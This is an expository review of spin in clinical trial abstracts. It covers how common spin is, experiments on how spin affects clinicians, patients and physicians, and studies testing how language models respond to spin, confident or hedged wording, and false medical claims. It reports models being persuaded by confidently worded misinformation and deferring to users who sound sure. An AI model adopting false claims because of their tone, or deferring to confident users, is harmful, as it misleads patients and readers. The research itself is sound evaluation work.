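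Second, the abstract emphasises a favourable secondary outcome, which is misleading reporting. The medians of 19.0 and 10.8 months describe only the patients whose tumours responded, 17.5% of each group or about 70 women in all. Randomisation made the full groups comparable, but not the responders within them. The abstract also gives a significant result for all patients, which avoids this problem but still concerns a secondary outcome. It omits deaths and time to treatment failure, neither of which significantly favoured drug A.

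The third move is to recommend drug A as a treatment option. Yavchitz and colleagues class unsupported recommendations as misleading interpretation, while Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, group them with extrapolation. The abstract contains no clearer case of extrapolation, such as a claim that drug A helps women live longer, inferred from the longer response of their tumours.

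An abstract free of spin can still make a firmer claim than its evidence supports. In the rewritten abstract, "not more effective" sounds like a finding of no benefit, although the data were compatible with a 26% lower rate of progression. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* examined 94 trial reports that did not claim a difference between treatments. For 54.2% of the comparisons, the authors concluded that there was no benefit, and only three of the reports mentioned uncertainty in their conclusions.

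### Why counting hedges misses spin

In the breast cancer example, the original, spun conclusion describes the results as "slightly favoring" drug A. The rewritten conclusion has no hedge like "slightly", so a program that counted hedges would rate the spun version as more cautious.

Authors can also create spin by choosing which comparison to report. Suppose pain scores fall by 20 points in patients taking a new drug and by 19 points in patients taking a placebo. An author could write, "Pain scores fell by 20 points in patients who took the drug (P < 0.001)." The sentence is accurate and contains neither a hedge nor a booster, but it compares the patients with their own earlier scores instead of with the placebo group, so readers can't tell that nearly all of the improvement would have happened without the drug.

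Secondary outcomes offer another opportunity for spin, because a trial that measures many of them may well produce a favourable significant result by chance. The author can report that result in plain language and say little about the rest.

Such choices are common. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found that, of 93 abstracts, 13 had results sections that focused on significant secondary outcomes, 10 on subgroups and 8 on changes within one group. In cancer trials that measured survival, *Evaluation of spin in oncology clinical trials* (2019) found that spin in abstract conclusions most often relied on a significant surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure such as tumour shrinkage. Chiu and colleagues describe 43 wound-care trial reports that named no clear primary outcome. Of these, 32 gave at least one non-significant result in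 the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract.

A reader often cannot detect this selection from the abstract alone. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* warns that conclusions by themselves "reveal very little" about whether they are overstated. To find a switched outcome, a reader has to compare what the researchers planned to measure with what they reported. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) gives the example of a trial whose planned primary outcome was pain severity and knee movement, but which reported only pain.

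Spin therefore complicates the contrast between judging by evidence and judging by wording. A reader who ignored tone and weighed only the reported results could still be misled, because the author chose which results to report.

### How common spin is

Boutron and colleagues (2010) examined 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified, non-significant primary outcome. The table shows where they found spin in these 72 reports.

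| Part of the report | Reports with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 18.0% |
| Abstract: results | 37.5% |
| Abstract: conclusions | 58.3% |
| Main text: results | 29.2% |
| Main text: discussion | 43.1% |
| Main text: conclusions | 50.0% |

Spin was slightly more common in the conclusions of abstracts (42 reports) than in those of the main text (36). Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of abstracts with spin in their conclusions was wide, from 46.1% to 69.8%.

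Chiu and colleagues later reviewed 35 reports on spin in the medical literature. Across 13 measurements of trial abstracts, the median rate of spin was 56.8%, but rates ranged from 9.7% to 83.6%. Much of this range comes from differences in the trials researchers examined. The median was 60.5% for trials with a non-significant primary outcome, which give authors the most reason to use spin. It was 16.3% in the two measurements that covered trials of whether one treatment was better than another, regardless of result, so the frequently quoted figure of nearly 60% does not apply to trials in general.

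Industry funding did not clearly explain the differences. Chiu and colleagues combined data on 1,110 studies and found that spin was about as common in industry-funded studies as in others (risk ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.34).

More recent counts vary by specialty. Among the cardiovascular trials, all with non-significant primary outcomes, 48% had spin in the abstract's conclusions. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found spin in about a third of the abstracts of trials with non-significant primary outcomes in the field's five highest-impact journals. *Spin in dental publications* reports rates from 30% to 86% across earlier studies.

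*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) found possible or probable spin in 43.5% of 529 abstracts of psychiatric trials from three leading journals. A language model judged the abstracts, and the sample included trials with significant results. When tested on abstracts with known labels, the model wrongly flagged 9% of those without spin. If it made errors at the same rate on the journal abstracts, the true figure would be about 38%. Perlis also found that spin became less common between 2013 and 2023.

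### How raters identify spin

Raters usually work from a form that lists known types of spin. In the 2010 study, two people read each article using a form the team had already tested. Chiu and colleagues found that 27 of 34 teams used more than one independent rater and 22 settled disagreements through discussion. Only two teams hid details such as the author, journal or funder from their raters, so a reputation for exaggeration could have influenced some judgements.

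Raters' agreement after discussion does not show how often they agreed at first. Chiu and colleagues describe the assessment of spin as subjective and report that 23 teams designed their own forms, but only 11 ran a pilot or tested reliability. Without such tests, readers cannot easily tell how much of a difference in spin between two specialties comes from the raters rather than the abstracts.

Spin is hardest to identify when an author has a good reason to mention a secondary result. A balanced abstract may report both a disappointing primary outcome and a promising secondary one, and *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes that raters cannot always distinguish this from an attempt to mislead. Experts also disagree about how severe some forms of spin are. In the survey by Yavchitz and colleagues, undisclosed conflicts of interest averaged −0.16 on a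 scale from −3 to +3, with a standard deviation of 1.78. Some respondents must have considered them among the worst forms of spin and others among the mildest.

Several teams have graded the severity of spin using criteria from the 2010 study. A conclusion has a high level of spin if, for example, it expresses no uncertainty, does not acknowledge the non-significant primary outcome, does not call for further trials, or recommends the treatment. Across eight reports, 30% of 474 abstracts of trials with non-significant results had a high level of spin.

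### The 2014 experiment on expert readers

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested whether spin changes readers' minds, which counts of spin do not show. Their randomised experiment, reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, used abstracts from 30 cancer trials. Each trial had two groups, at least 100 patients and no significant primary outcome, and its abstract overstated the benefit of the treatment. Two trained evaluators checked the abstracts for spin and discussed any disagreements.

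The researchers then wrote a spin-free version of each abstract, within 25 words of the original's length. They removed authors, journals, titles and trial names from both versions and replaced treatment names with labels such as "treatment A", so readers could not rely on what they already knew about a drug or a famous trial. The breast cancer abstract above comes from one of these pairs. Yun and colleagues later gave the same 60 abstracts to language models.

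The 300 participants were clinicians with research experience, including trial investigators and people who had written trial reports. Each read a randomly assigned abstract, either with spin or without, and none knew the hypothesis. They answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average answers.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | P |
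|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would treatment A benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | .030 |
| How rigorous was the study's methodology? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | .034 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | .18 |
| Are you interested in reading the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | .029 |
| Would another trial of the treatment be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | .061 |

Spin raised the average rating of benefit, the primary outcome, by 0.71 points. The 95% confidence interval was 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate. Most of these experts were doubtful about the treatments even with spin, when the average rating was 3.6, well below the middle of the scale.

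Readers of the spun abstracts also rated the same trials as less rigorous. They may have noticed the exaggeration and trusted the researchers less, or the trials may have looked poorly conducted because some spun abstracts did not identify the primary outcome or fully report its result. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the result is a secondary outcome that would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five questions. Still, it suggests that readers' opinions of a treatment and of a study can move in opposite directions, so researchers should measure them separately.

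The abstracts in each pair described the same trial, but they differed in more than wording. In the breast cancer example, only the rewritten version reported how many patients had died. Some of the 0.71-point difference may therefore be a reasonable response to different information. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter would have to report identical results in both versions and change only the words around them.

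### Later experiments on patients and doctors

Spin in an abstract often reaches the public. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* traced 41 trials from journal to newspaper. Of the 17 with spin in the abstract, 16 had the same spin in the press release and the news. Among the other 24, only three press releases introduced spin.

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, tested how news stories with spin affect patients. They chose 30 such stories and rewrote them without the spin. Then 900 members of an online patient community each read one story and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

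| Research described in the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These effects are two to three times as large as the one on expert readers. Patients probably have less practice interpreting research, and news stories tend to give fewer details for checking a claim. But the rewritten stories also included new warnings, such as that less than 1% of drugs tested in animals or cell cultures are approved for patients. The differences therefore combine the effects of removing spin and adding warnings, and the warnings alone might have lowered the ratings.

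The type of research seems to have mattered less. With spin, average ratings were almost the same for laboratory studies and randomised trials, although a treatment that works in mice is far less certain to help people. Without spin, the randomised trials received the lowest ratings. The stories described different treatments, so the comparison between rows is not controlled, but it gives no sign that these readers trusted stronger study designs more.

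An experiment in Japan produced a more reassuring result. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019), 567 primary care physicians each read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion and rated the conclusion's validity from 0 to 10. The researchers added the missing information to abstracts that did not properly report the primary outcome. They report that the physicians then judged the abstracts soundly whether or not the conclusion was overstated.

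This suggests that spin does more harm when the author hides the main result than when they draw too bold a conclusion from it. But the comparison with the 2014 experiment is loose, because the Japanese study used only four trial abstracts and recruited different kinds of doctors. Its question was also about the validity of the conclusion rather than the benefit of the treatment.

Of the 286 Japanese doctors who read an overstated conclusion, 44% still accepted it, giving it a score of 5 or more, compared with nearly 60% of those who read a fair one. Doctors who had led clinical research were more sceptical of both kinds of conclusion, but only slightly better at telling them apart. Among these doctors, 33% accepted an overstated conclusion and 50% a fair one, compared with 51% and about 60% of the other doctors.

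## Experiments that reword a study's abstract

Yun and colleagues tested 22 language models on all 60 abstracts from the 2014 experiment on clinicians. Half of the abstracts contained spin. Seven models were commercial (including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), eight were general open models, and seven were open models adapted to biomedicine. The newest models date from around the end of 2024.

Each model had three tasks. In the first, it read a short definition of spin and answered yes or no when asked whether an abstract contained any. In the second, it answered the clinicians' five questions on the same 0-to-10 scale. In the third, it explained the abstract in language suitable for a ten-year-old. The models rated one abstract at a time, so they could not compare the two versions.

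### Recognising spin and resisting it

On average, the models rated a treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The clinicians' ratings had differed by only 0.71 points. The difference was larger than that for every model, ranging from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 points for AlpaCare 7B, both biomedical models.

Many of the models could identify spin when asked. Their mean accuracy was 0.67, where guessing would give 0.50, although some scored close to 0.50 because they gave the same answer for every abstract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, classifying 58 of the 60 abstracts correctly (0.97), but it still rated treatments 2.50 points higher when the abstract contained spin. Six models detected spin with accuracy above 0.80, and spin generally affected their ratings more than it had affected the clinicians'. Biomedical training made little difference to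 detection, since the biomedical models averaged 0.63 and the general open models 0.64.

The prompts may explain part of the gap between detecting spin and resisting it. The rating prompt did not mention spin and required a number without any explanation, so even a model that could detect spin was not told to look for it and had no space to write out its reasoning. The clinicians did not know the purpose of their experiment either, but they could think before they answered.

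The clinicians had rated trials as 0.59 points less rigorous, on average, when the abstract contained spin. Spin changed the models' ratings of rigour much less than their ratings of benefit, and the models generally lowered their rigour ratings for spun abstracts less than the clinicians had.

### Spin in plain-language summaries

Yun and colleagues also tested whether spin in an abstract carries over into plain-language summaries. They had three of the models rate the treatments again, using the summaries that all 22 models had written. The table shows how much more beneficial each rater judged the treatments when the original abstract contained spin.

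| Model giving the ratings | From the abstracts | From the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

The summaries preserved almost all of the difference, with little variation between the models that wrote them. No people rated the summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown.

OpenBioLLM 70B's two summaries of one trial differed in emphasis depending on whether the abstract was spun. The trial tested a treatment for people with one to three brain tumours who had already had surgery or radiosurgery. Both summaries report that the treatment did not help patients live longer or stay independent for longer. The summary of the spun abstract ends with the lower risk of tumours returning. The other ends with the finding that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes, and is the only one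 to mention side effects.

### Prompts that reduced the difference

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of warning the models about spin. In the first, the prompt included a correct label for whether the abstract contained spin. In the second, it included the model's own earlier answer to that question. In the third, the model decided whether the abstract contained spin and then rated the treatment in the same response. The table gives the effect of spin on ratings of benefit for five models and for the average of all 22.

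| Model | No warning | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| Average of 22 models | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

Prompting the models to detect spin before rating reduced its effect in every model, including those that detected it poorly. The average effect with this prompt was 1.14 points, close to the clinicians' 0.71.

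However, all three prompts also told the models to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin. A model could cut the average difference from 3.38 to 1.38 by subtracting two points from its rating of every abstract correctly labelled as spin, without reading the results more carefully. Yun and colleagues could have tested this by giving some abstracts the wrong label. If the ratings followed the label even when it was wrong, the model would be responding to the warning rather than checking the abstract.

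A smaller difference is also not always an improvement. AlpaCare 7B went from strongly favouring the spun abstracts to favouring the neutral ones, which is an error in the other direction. In one example, a correct label lowered GPT-4o Mini's ratings from 7 to 6 for the spun version and from 3 to 2 for the neutral one, so the difference stayed the same.

### Abstracts from other specialties

Thirty pairs from a single specialty is a small sample, so Yun and colleagues collected 150 more abstracts in which earlier researchers had found spin. These abstracts came from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, following the instructions the human writers had used in 2014.

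Spin raised ratings of benefit by 1.99 points on these abstracts. Correct labels reduced the effect to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it at 2.00. Poor detection probably explains why the models' own labels didn't help, because mean accuracy fell to 0.60 on this set, and wrongly labeling a spun abstract as free of spin makes it seem more trustworthy. Detecting spin before rating helped somewhat, but less than on the cancer abstracts. No clinicians rated the new pairs, so there is no human figure to compare with 1.99.

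### Differences in content between paired abstracts

These results show that a model's assessment of a treatment depends on how the authors report the trial. But the two versions of an abstract often contain different results, as in the breast cancer example, so the effect may not be due to wording.

Another pair in Yun and colleagues' paper differs even more. The trial tested whether an additional procedure, "intervention A", helped doctors find precancerous changes during colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix.

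| | Spun version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the comparison | Those with mildly abnormal smear results | All women |
| Changes found with intervention A | 14.4% | 21.8% |
| Changes found without it | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| P value | .035 (one-sided) | .143 |
| Rating of benefit by GPT-4o Mini | 7 | 3 |

A reader who ignored tone could still prefer the spun version, because it reports a larger improvement and a smaller P value. A careful reader would notice that the result covers only some of the women and that the P value comes from a one-sided test, which roughly halves it by looking for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about .07, which is not significant. Even so, part of GPT-4o Mini's four-point difference is a response to these numbers rather than to tone.

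The comparison with the clinicians is still partly valid despite this objection. They read the same pairs, so differences in content cannot by themselves explain why the models' ratings changed nearly five times as much. The models may have given more weight to tone, or they may have accepted selected results that an experienced clinician would discount. The clinicians' ratings also had less room to change, since the clinicians doubted most of the treatments and gave the spun versions an average of only 3.6, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

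The 150 additional pairs may be closer to a test of wording. If GPT-4o worked from the abstract alone, it could remove or reorder results but could not restore any that the authors had left out. That might be one reason the effect was smaller. However, Yun and colleagues attribute the drop to using a model to write the neutral versions, and the trials were also different.

### Requirements for a test of wording

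A test of wording could use two versions of the breast cancer trial's abstract, both reporting the same hazard ratio, confidence interval and P value. One version would conclude that treatment A "clearly performs as well as" treatment B, and the other that it "may perform as well". Someone who did not know the purpose of the experiment could list the facts in each version to confirm that they matched.

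The experimenter should also ask the model about something that is the same in both versions of the abstract, such as the quality of the trial or the probability that the drug works. "The drug may work" is a weaker claim than "the drug works", and so more likely to be true. A model that rated the hedged sentence as more believable would be correct.

A version of the abstract with neither hedges nor boosters would also help, by showing whether confident wording raises ratings or cautious wording lowers them. Another version could change the style but not the confidence, to test whether rewriting alone affects the ratings.

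### Confident and hedged versions of 504 papers

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with machine-learning papers and newer models. The 504 papers had been submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, which accepted half of them. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a hedged style, with instructions to leave every claim, result and number unchanged. Six other models then reviewed one version at a time and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

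| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Same score | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 55% | 0.31 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 0.78 |

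All six models scored the confident versions higher on average. The differences were small, but they can change whether a paper near the threshold is accepted. When acceptance required a score above 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version for 2.8%.

The models also gave each paper's evidence a separate score from 1 to 4, according to how convincingly the experiments supported the claims. All six tended to score the evidence higher in the confident version, although the experiments were the same. This is the most direct support so far for the wording hypothesis, since their rating of the evidence itself changed with the tone.

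Chance variation between reviews is unlikely to explain the result. A model's scores for the same paper typically varied by half a point or more across repeated reviews, but that variation should favour each version equally often. Rewriting alone does not explain the result either. Claude Opus 5 also produced versions with features typical of native and non-native English. Overall scores did not differ significantly between these two versions, even though they changed more of the original sentences than the confident and hedged versions did.

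Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions above the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the confident versions below them. The hedged versions differed much more from the originals than the confident versions did, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

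Macharla Vasu and colleagues then changed hedges and boosters separately and had three of the models review the results. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores all three models gave. Removing the added boosters lowered scores only from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered their scores further, perhaps because a paper that is both tentative and emphatic reads oddly. A program inserted these words by rule, which may have made some sentences awkward.

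The hedged versions may not have kept quite the same content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked the content with automatic measures, including one that scores factual consistency with the original from 0 to 1. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged versions 0.895, or 0.935 after hedges and boosters were removed. In a sample passage, the researchers "evaluate" two properties in the original but "attempt to assess" them in the hedged version, which leaves open whether they succeeded. A reviewer could reasonably give a lower score to a paper that described its methods this way.

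A model's judgement can depend on both a paper's quality and its wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the confident versions by 40% to 6%, and did so at similar rates for accepted and rejected papers. When it scored the originals, it also distinguished accepted from rejected papers, with an AUROC of 0.71 (0.5 is chance).

The wording effects here, from 0.14 to 0.78 points, are far smaller than the 3.38 points that Yun and colleagues found on a similar scale. This suggests that selective reporting, rather than tone, caused much of the effect of spin. But the results are not directly comparable, because the newer models may be less sensitive to spin and a full paper gives a reviewer many more details to judge than an abstract.

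### Conclusions without an abstract

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed raters only a study's conclusion, without the results that a reader of an abstract could check it against. They wrote each of 18 findings from psychology and medicine in three ways: as a general statement ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and 432 people rated each sentence's credibility on a five-point scale.

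Across all raters, hedged sentences scored 0.14 points lower than general statements, and past-tense sentences scored 0.05 points higher. The effects on the two models did not differ significantly from those on laypeople. Since a hedged claim is more likely to be true, the lower scores suggest that raters treated the hedge as a sign of weak support. That may be sensible when a reader has no other information.

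The models differed from people much more in their overall credibility ratings. ChatGPT-5 rated the general statements 1.05 points more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.69 points higher. Psychologists and biomedical researchers were more doubtful than laypeople. Some findings, such as the one about statins, may have been in the models' training data, in which case the ratings would reflect that data as well as the sentence being rated.

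### False claims in confident, formal or clinical language

In earlier experiments, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 certainty phrases to trivia questions rather than to scientific studies. A model had to complete a line such as "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's...". Confident phrases made GPT-3 less accurate. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The difference was smaller for GPT-4, which averaged 79.3% with confident phrases and 82.2% with hedges.

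Zhou and colleagues looked for a cause in the Pile, a public collection of training text. In its question-and-answer forums, phrases such as "I'm sure" were more than twice as common in questions as in answers, while those such as "maybe it's" were about twice as common in answers. A model that learned this pattern might associate confident phrases with people who did not know the answer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training data. Their prompts also contained no claim for the model to accept or reject, so the experiment shows that certainty phrases affect answers but does not show that they make claims more believable.

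More recent experiments put a false claim in the prompt and check whether the model adopts it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded 3,462 false statements in 19 ways and gave them to open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They counted only facts that a model got right without the false statement. After reading the statement, the model answered two questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. It counted as persuaded only if it got both wrong.

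Formal wording ("The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London") and appeals to a reference work were significantly more persuasive than average across the models. Commands to remember the claim and sentences phrased as if for a small child were too, so persuasive wording did not have to sound authoritative. Claims with "might" were significantly less persuasive than average, while claims with "definitely" did not differ significantly from it. Similarly, in the reviews of machine-learning papers, hedges reduced a model's confidence more reliably than boosters increased it.

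Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer of the false claims, but Qwen models trained to follow instructions did not improve with size. The results may differ for scientific claims, because a model is less likely to have learned the right answer than it is for capital cities, and so may accept a false claim more readily.

*Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Mahmud Omar and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2026) tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. False advice in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than false advice in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, who co-led the research, concluded that models can treat "confident medical language as true by default".

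The comparison does not isolate the effect of confident language. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers inserted one false recommendation into each real discharge note and took the social media texts from public forums. The texts therefore differed in source, format and subject as well as tone. A model might trust a discharge note because a hospital wrote it, or because everything else in it was correct. To test the effect of the language, the researchers would need two versions of the same note, with the same false recommendation worded confidently in one and hesitantly in the other.

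*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) comes closer, because it varied the tone of misinformation in medical questions. An assertive tone had the largest effect of the factors it examined. Commercial models were initially more accurate than open ones, but they were more influenced by misinformation in definitive, authoritative language. Their greater medical knowledge evidently did not protect them, perhaps because models trained to be helpful also learn to defer to users who sound sure. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which models were more likely to agree with users who wrote confidently or claimed authority.

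Deference to a user, trust in a confident author and trust in a source are different problems, but experiments can easily mix them. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a series of notes, from "one source suggests" to "according to the verified source". Each step changes both how firmly the note states the wrong answer and who is said to support it. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) avoids a similar problem by varying source and evidence independently. For 12 health claims, it varies the source in four steps, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the supporting study in four steps, from a small pilot to a randomised trial at several sites.

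## Experiments that vary the strength of the evidence

These experiments change the strength of the evidence while keeping the wording fixed, the reverse of a rewording experiment. If a model tracks the quality of evidence, its confidence should rise by the right amount when the results get stronger. A model that went from doubt to near-certainty after one small trial would be responding to the evidence but giving it too much weight.

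### Weight of evidence

Percentage points are a poor measure of how far a belief has moved. A change from 50% to 59% is modest, but a change from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred. Researchers therefore often use odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The weight of evidence is the change in the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

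weight = ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)],

where p₁ is the probability before the evidence and p₂ the probability after it.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the invented pneumonia drug working, and raises it to 0.8 after reading about a trial of 12,000 patients. The weight is the change in log odds, ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39. If a study of 18 patients instead raised the probability to 0.6, the weight would be ln 1.5 − ln 1 = 0.41. The large trial would have more than three times the weight of the small study.

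Log-odds are convenient because they simplify Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational reader should update. Under the rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the same result should add the same amount to the log-odds wherever the reader starts. A Bayes factor of 4 moves an undecided reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and a sceptic's from 0.2 to 0.5, adding 1.39 to the log-odds in both cases. Researchers can therefore compare models with different prior knowledge of a topic, as long as they record the probability each model assigns to the claim before showing it the evidence.

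We can't tell whether a model weighs a result correctly from the weight alone, because nobody knows the true Bayes factor for most real studies. One solution is to collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened.

### Forecasting hidden experimental results

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used this approach with about 96,000 biological hypotheses that experiments had already tested. For each hypothesis, they hid the result of the experiment that tested it and showed a model up to 16 results from other experiments. The model gave the probability that the hidden result supported the hypothesis.

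| Data | Typical hypothesis | What counts as support |
|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on cancer cells | Drug D makes gene G more active in cell line C | Activity rises by more than 41%, with an adjusted P value below .05 |
| Gene knockouts in cancer cells | Cell line C needs gene G to grow | Removing the gene clearly slows growth |
| Genetic associations in people | Variant S raises trait T | An association in that direction with P < 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

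Igoe and colleagues aimed for a mix of about 60% related results and 40% unrelated ones, in random order. One hypothesis, for example, was that the drug belumosudil makes a gene called SGMS2 less active in a line of colorectal cancer cells. Two of the seven results in the prompt involved belumosudil. It had made the gene more active in lung cancer cells, with very strong statistical support, and slightly more active in another line of colorectal cancer cells. The other five results involved different drugs and were not significant. A model that Igoe and colleagues had trained for the task gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.20. The hypothesis was wrong, since the drug had made the gene more active in the hidden experiment.

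For 768 of the hypotheses, the researchers asked the model for a forecast with no evidence and then for a new one after adding each result. The change in log-odds from one forecast to the next is the weight the model gave to the added result.

They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, using a score that rewards accurate probabilities. One states a probability immediately, another reasons first, and the third is a classifier that outputs a number directly.

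Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol tended to give higher probabilities to hypotheses that held than to those that did not, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74 (0.5 is chance). But their probabilities were less accurate overall than answering 0.5 every time, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis held, 0 if not), so lower is better. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.288, while always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The best version of Ibis0 scored 0.177.

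The untrained models' main error was assigning probabilities that were too low, which the design may partly explain. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half were correct, but only about 9% of the original drug measurements and 10% of the gene knockouts were positive. Given those rates, low starting probabilities would be sensible. Claude Opus 5 did beat the constant forecast on genetic associations (0.202), where the database consists mostly of positive findings. Telling models to start from 0.5 improved calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses. A simple rescaling, fitted to known outcomes, reduced Claude Opus 5's overall score to 0.200 without changing how well it ranked hypotheses, so most of its error came from how it used the probability scale.

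### Overreaction to individual results

Igoe and colleagues then tested whether the weights were the right size. They compared forecasts that started from similar probabilities and checked how often the hypothesis held after large, small and near-zero updates. If a model's weights are correct, the odds of holding should be four times as high for hypotheses that gain a weight of 1.39 as for those whose forecast barely moved. The slope that summarises this comparison is 1 when updates are the right size on average and below 1 when they are too large.

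Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had the lowest, 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. When it moved its forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, the outcomes justified a move to only about 0.54. The version of Ibis0 that answers immediately came closest to the ideal, at 0.89. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol fell in between. The Ibis0 classifier made the most accurate forecasts overall, but its slope was only 0.41, so a model can reach good final forecasts through updates that are too large.

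The slopes probably overstate how much models that write out their probabilities overreact. Igoe and colleagues took one answer at each step, and these answers vary randomly. Random variation looks like an update that the outcomes don't justify, which pulls the slope toward zero. The classifier gives the same answer every time, so random variation can't explain its overreaction.

Large changes in the evidence did not always change a model's answer much. All 16 results together moved Claude Opus 5 toward the correct answer by an average weight of 0.32 in natural logarithms (converted from the decibans that Igoe and colleagues use). That is less than a change in probability from 0.5 to 0.6. Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest, by 1.01, but also had the worst Brier score. A large shift does not show that a model can tell good evidence from bad, because a model that reacts strongly to all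 evidence would also react strongly to good evidence.

Qwen3 also combined results inconsistently. The weight of a supporting result and a matching opposing result together should equal the sum of their separate weights. Without reasoning, Qwen3 was off by 1.74, more than the step from 0.5 to 0.8. Training it to state accurate probabilities cut the discrepancy to less than 0.23.

Much of what the models learned in training was specific to a field. When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in separating correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. Even the improvement in calibration may have transferred only because half of the hypotheses in each field were correct.

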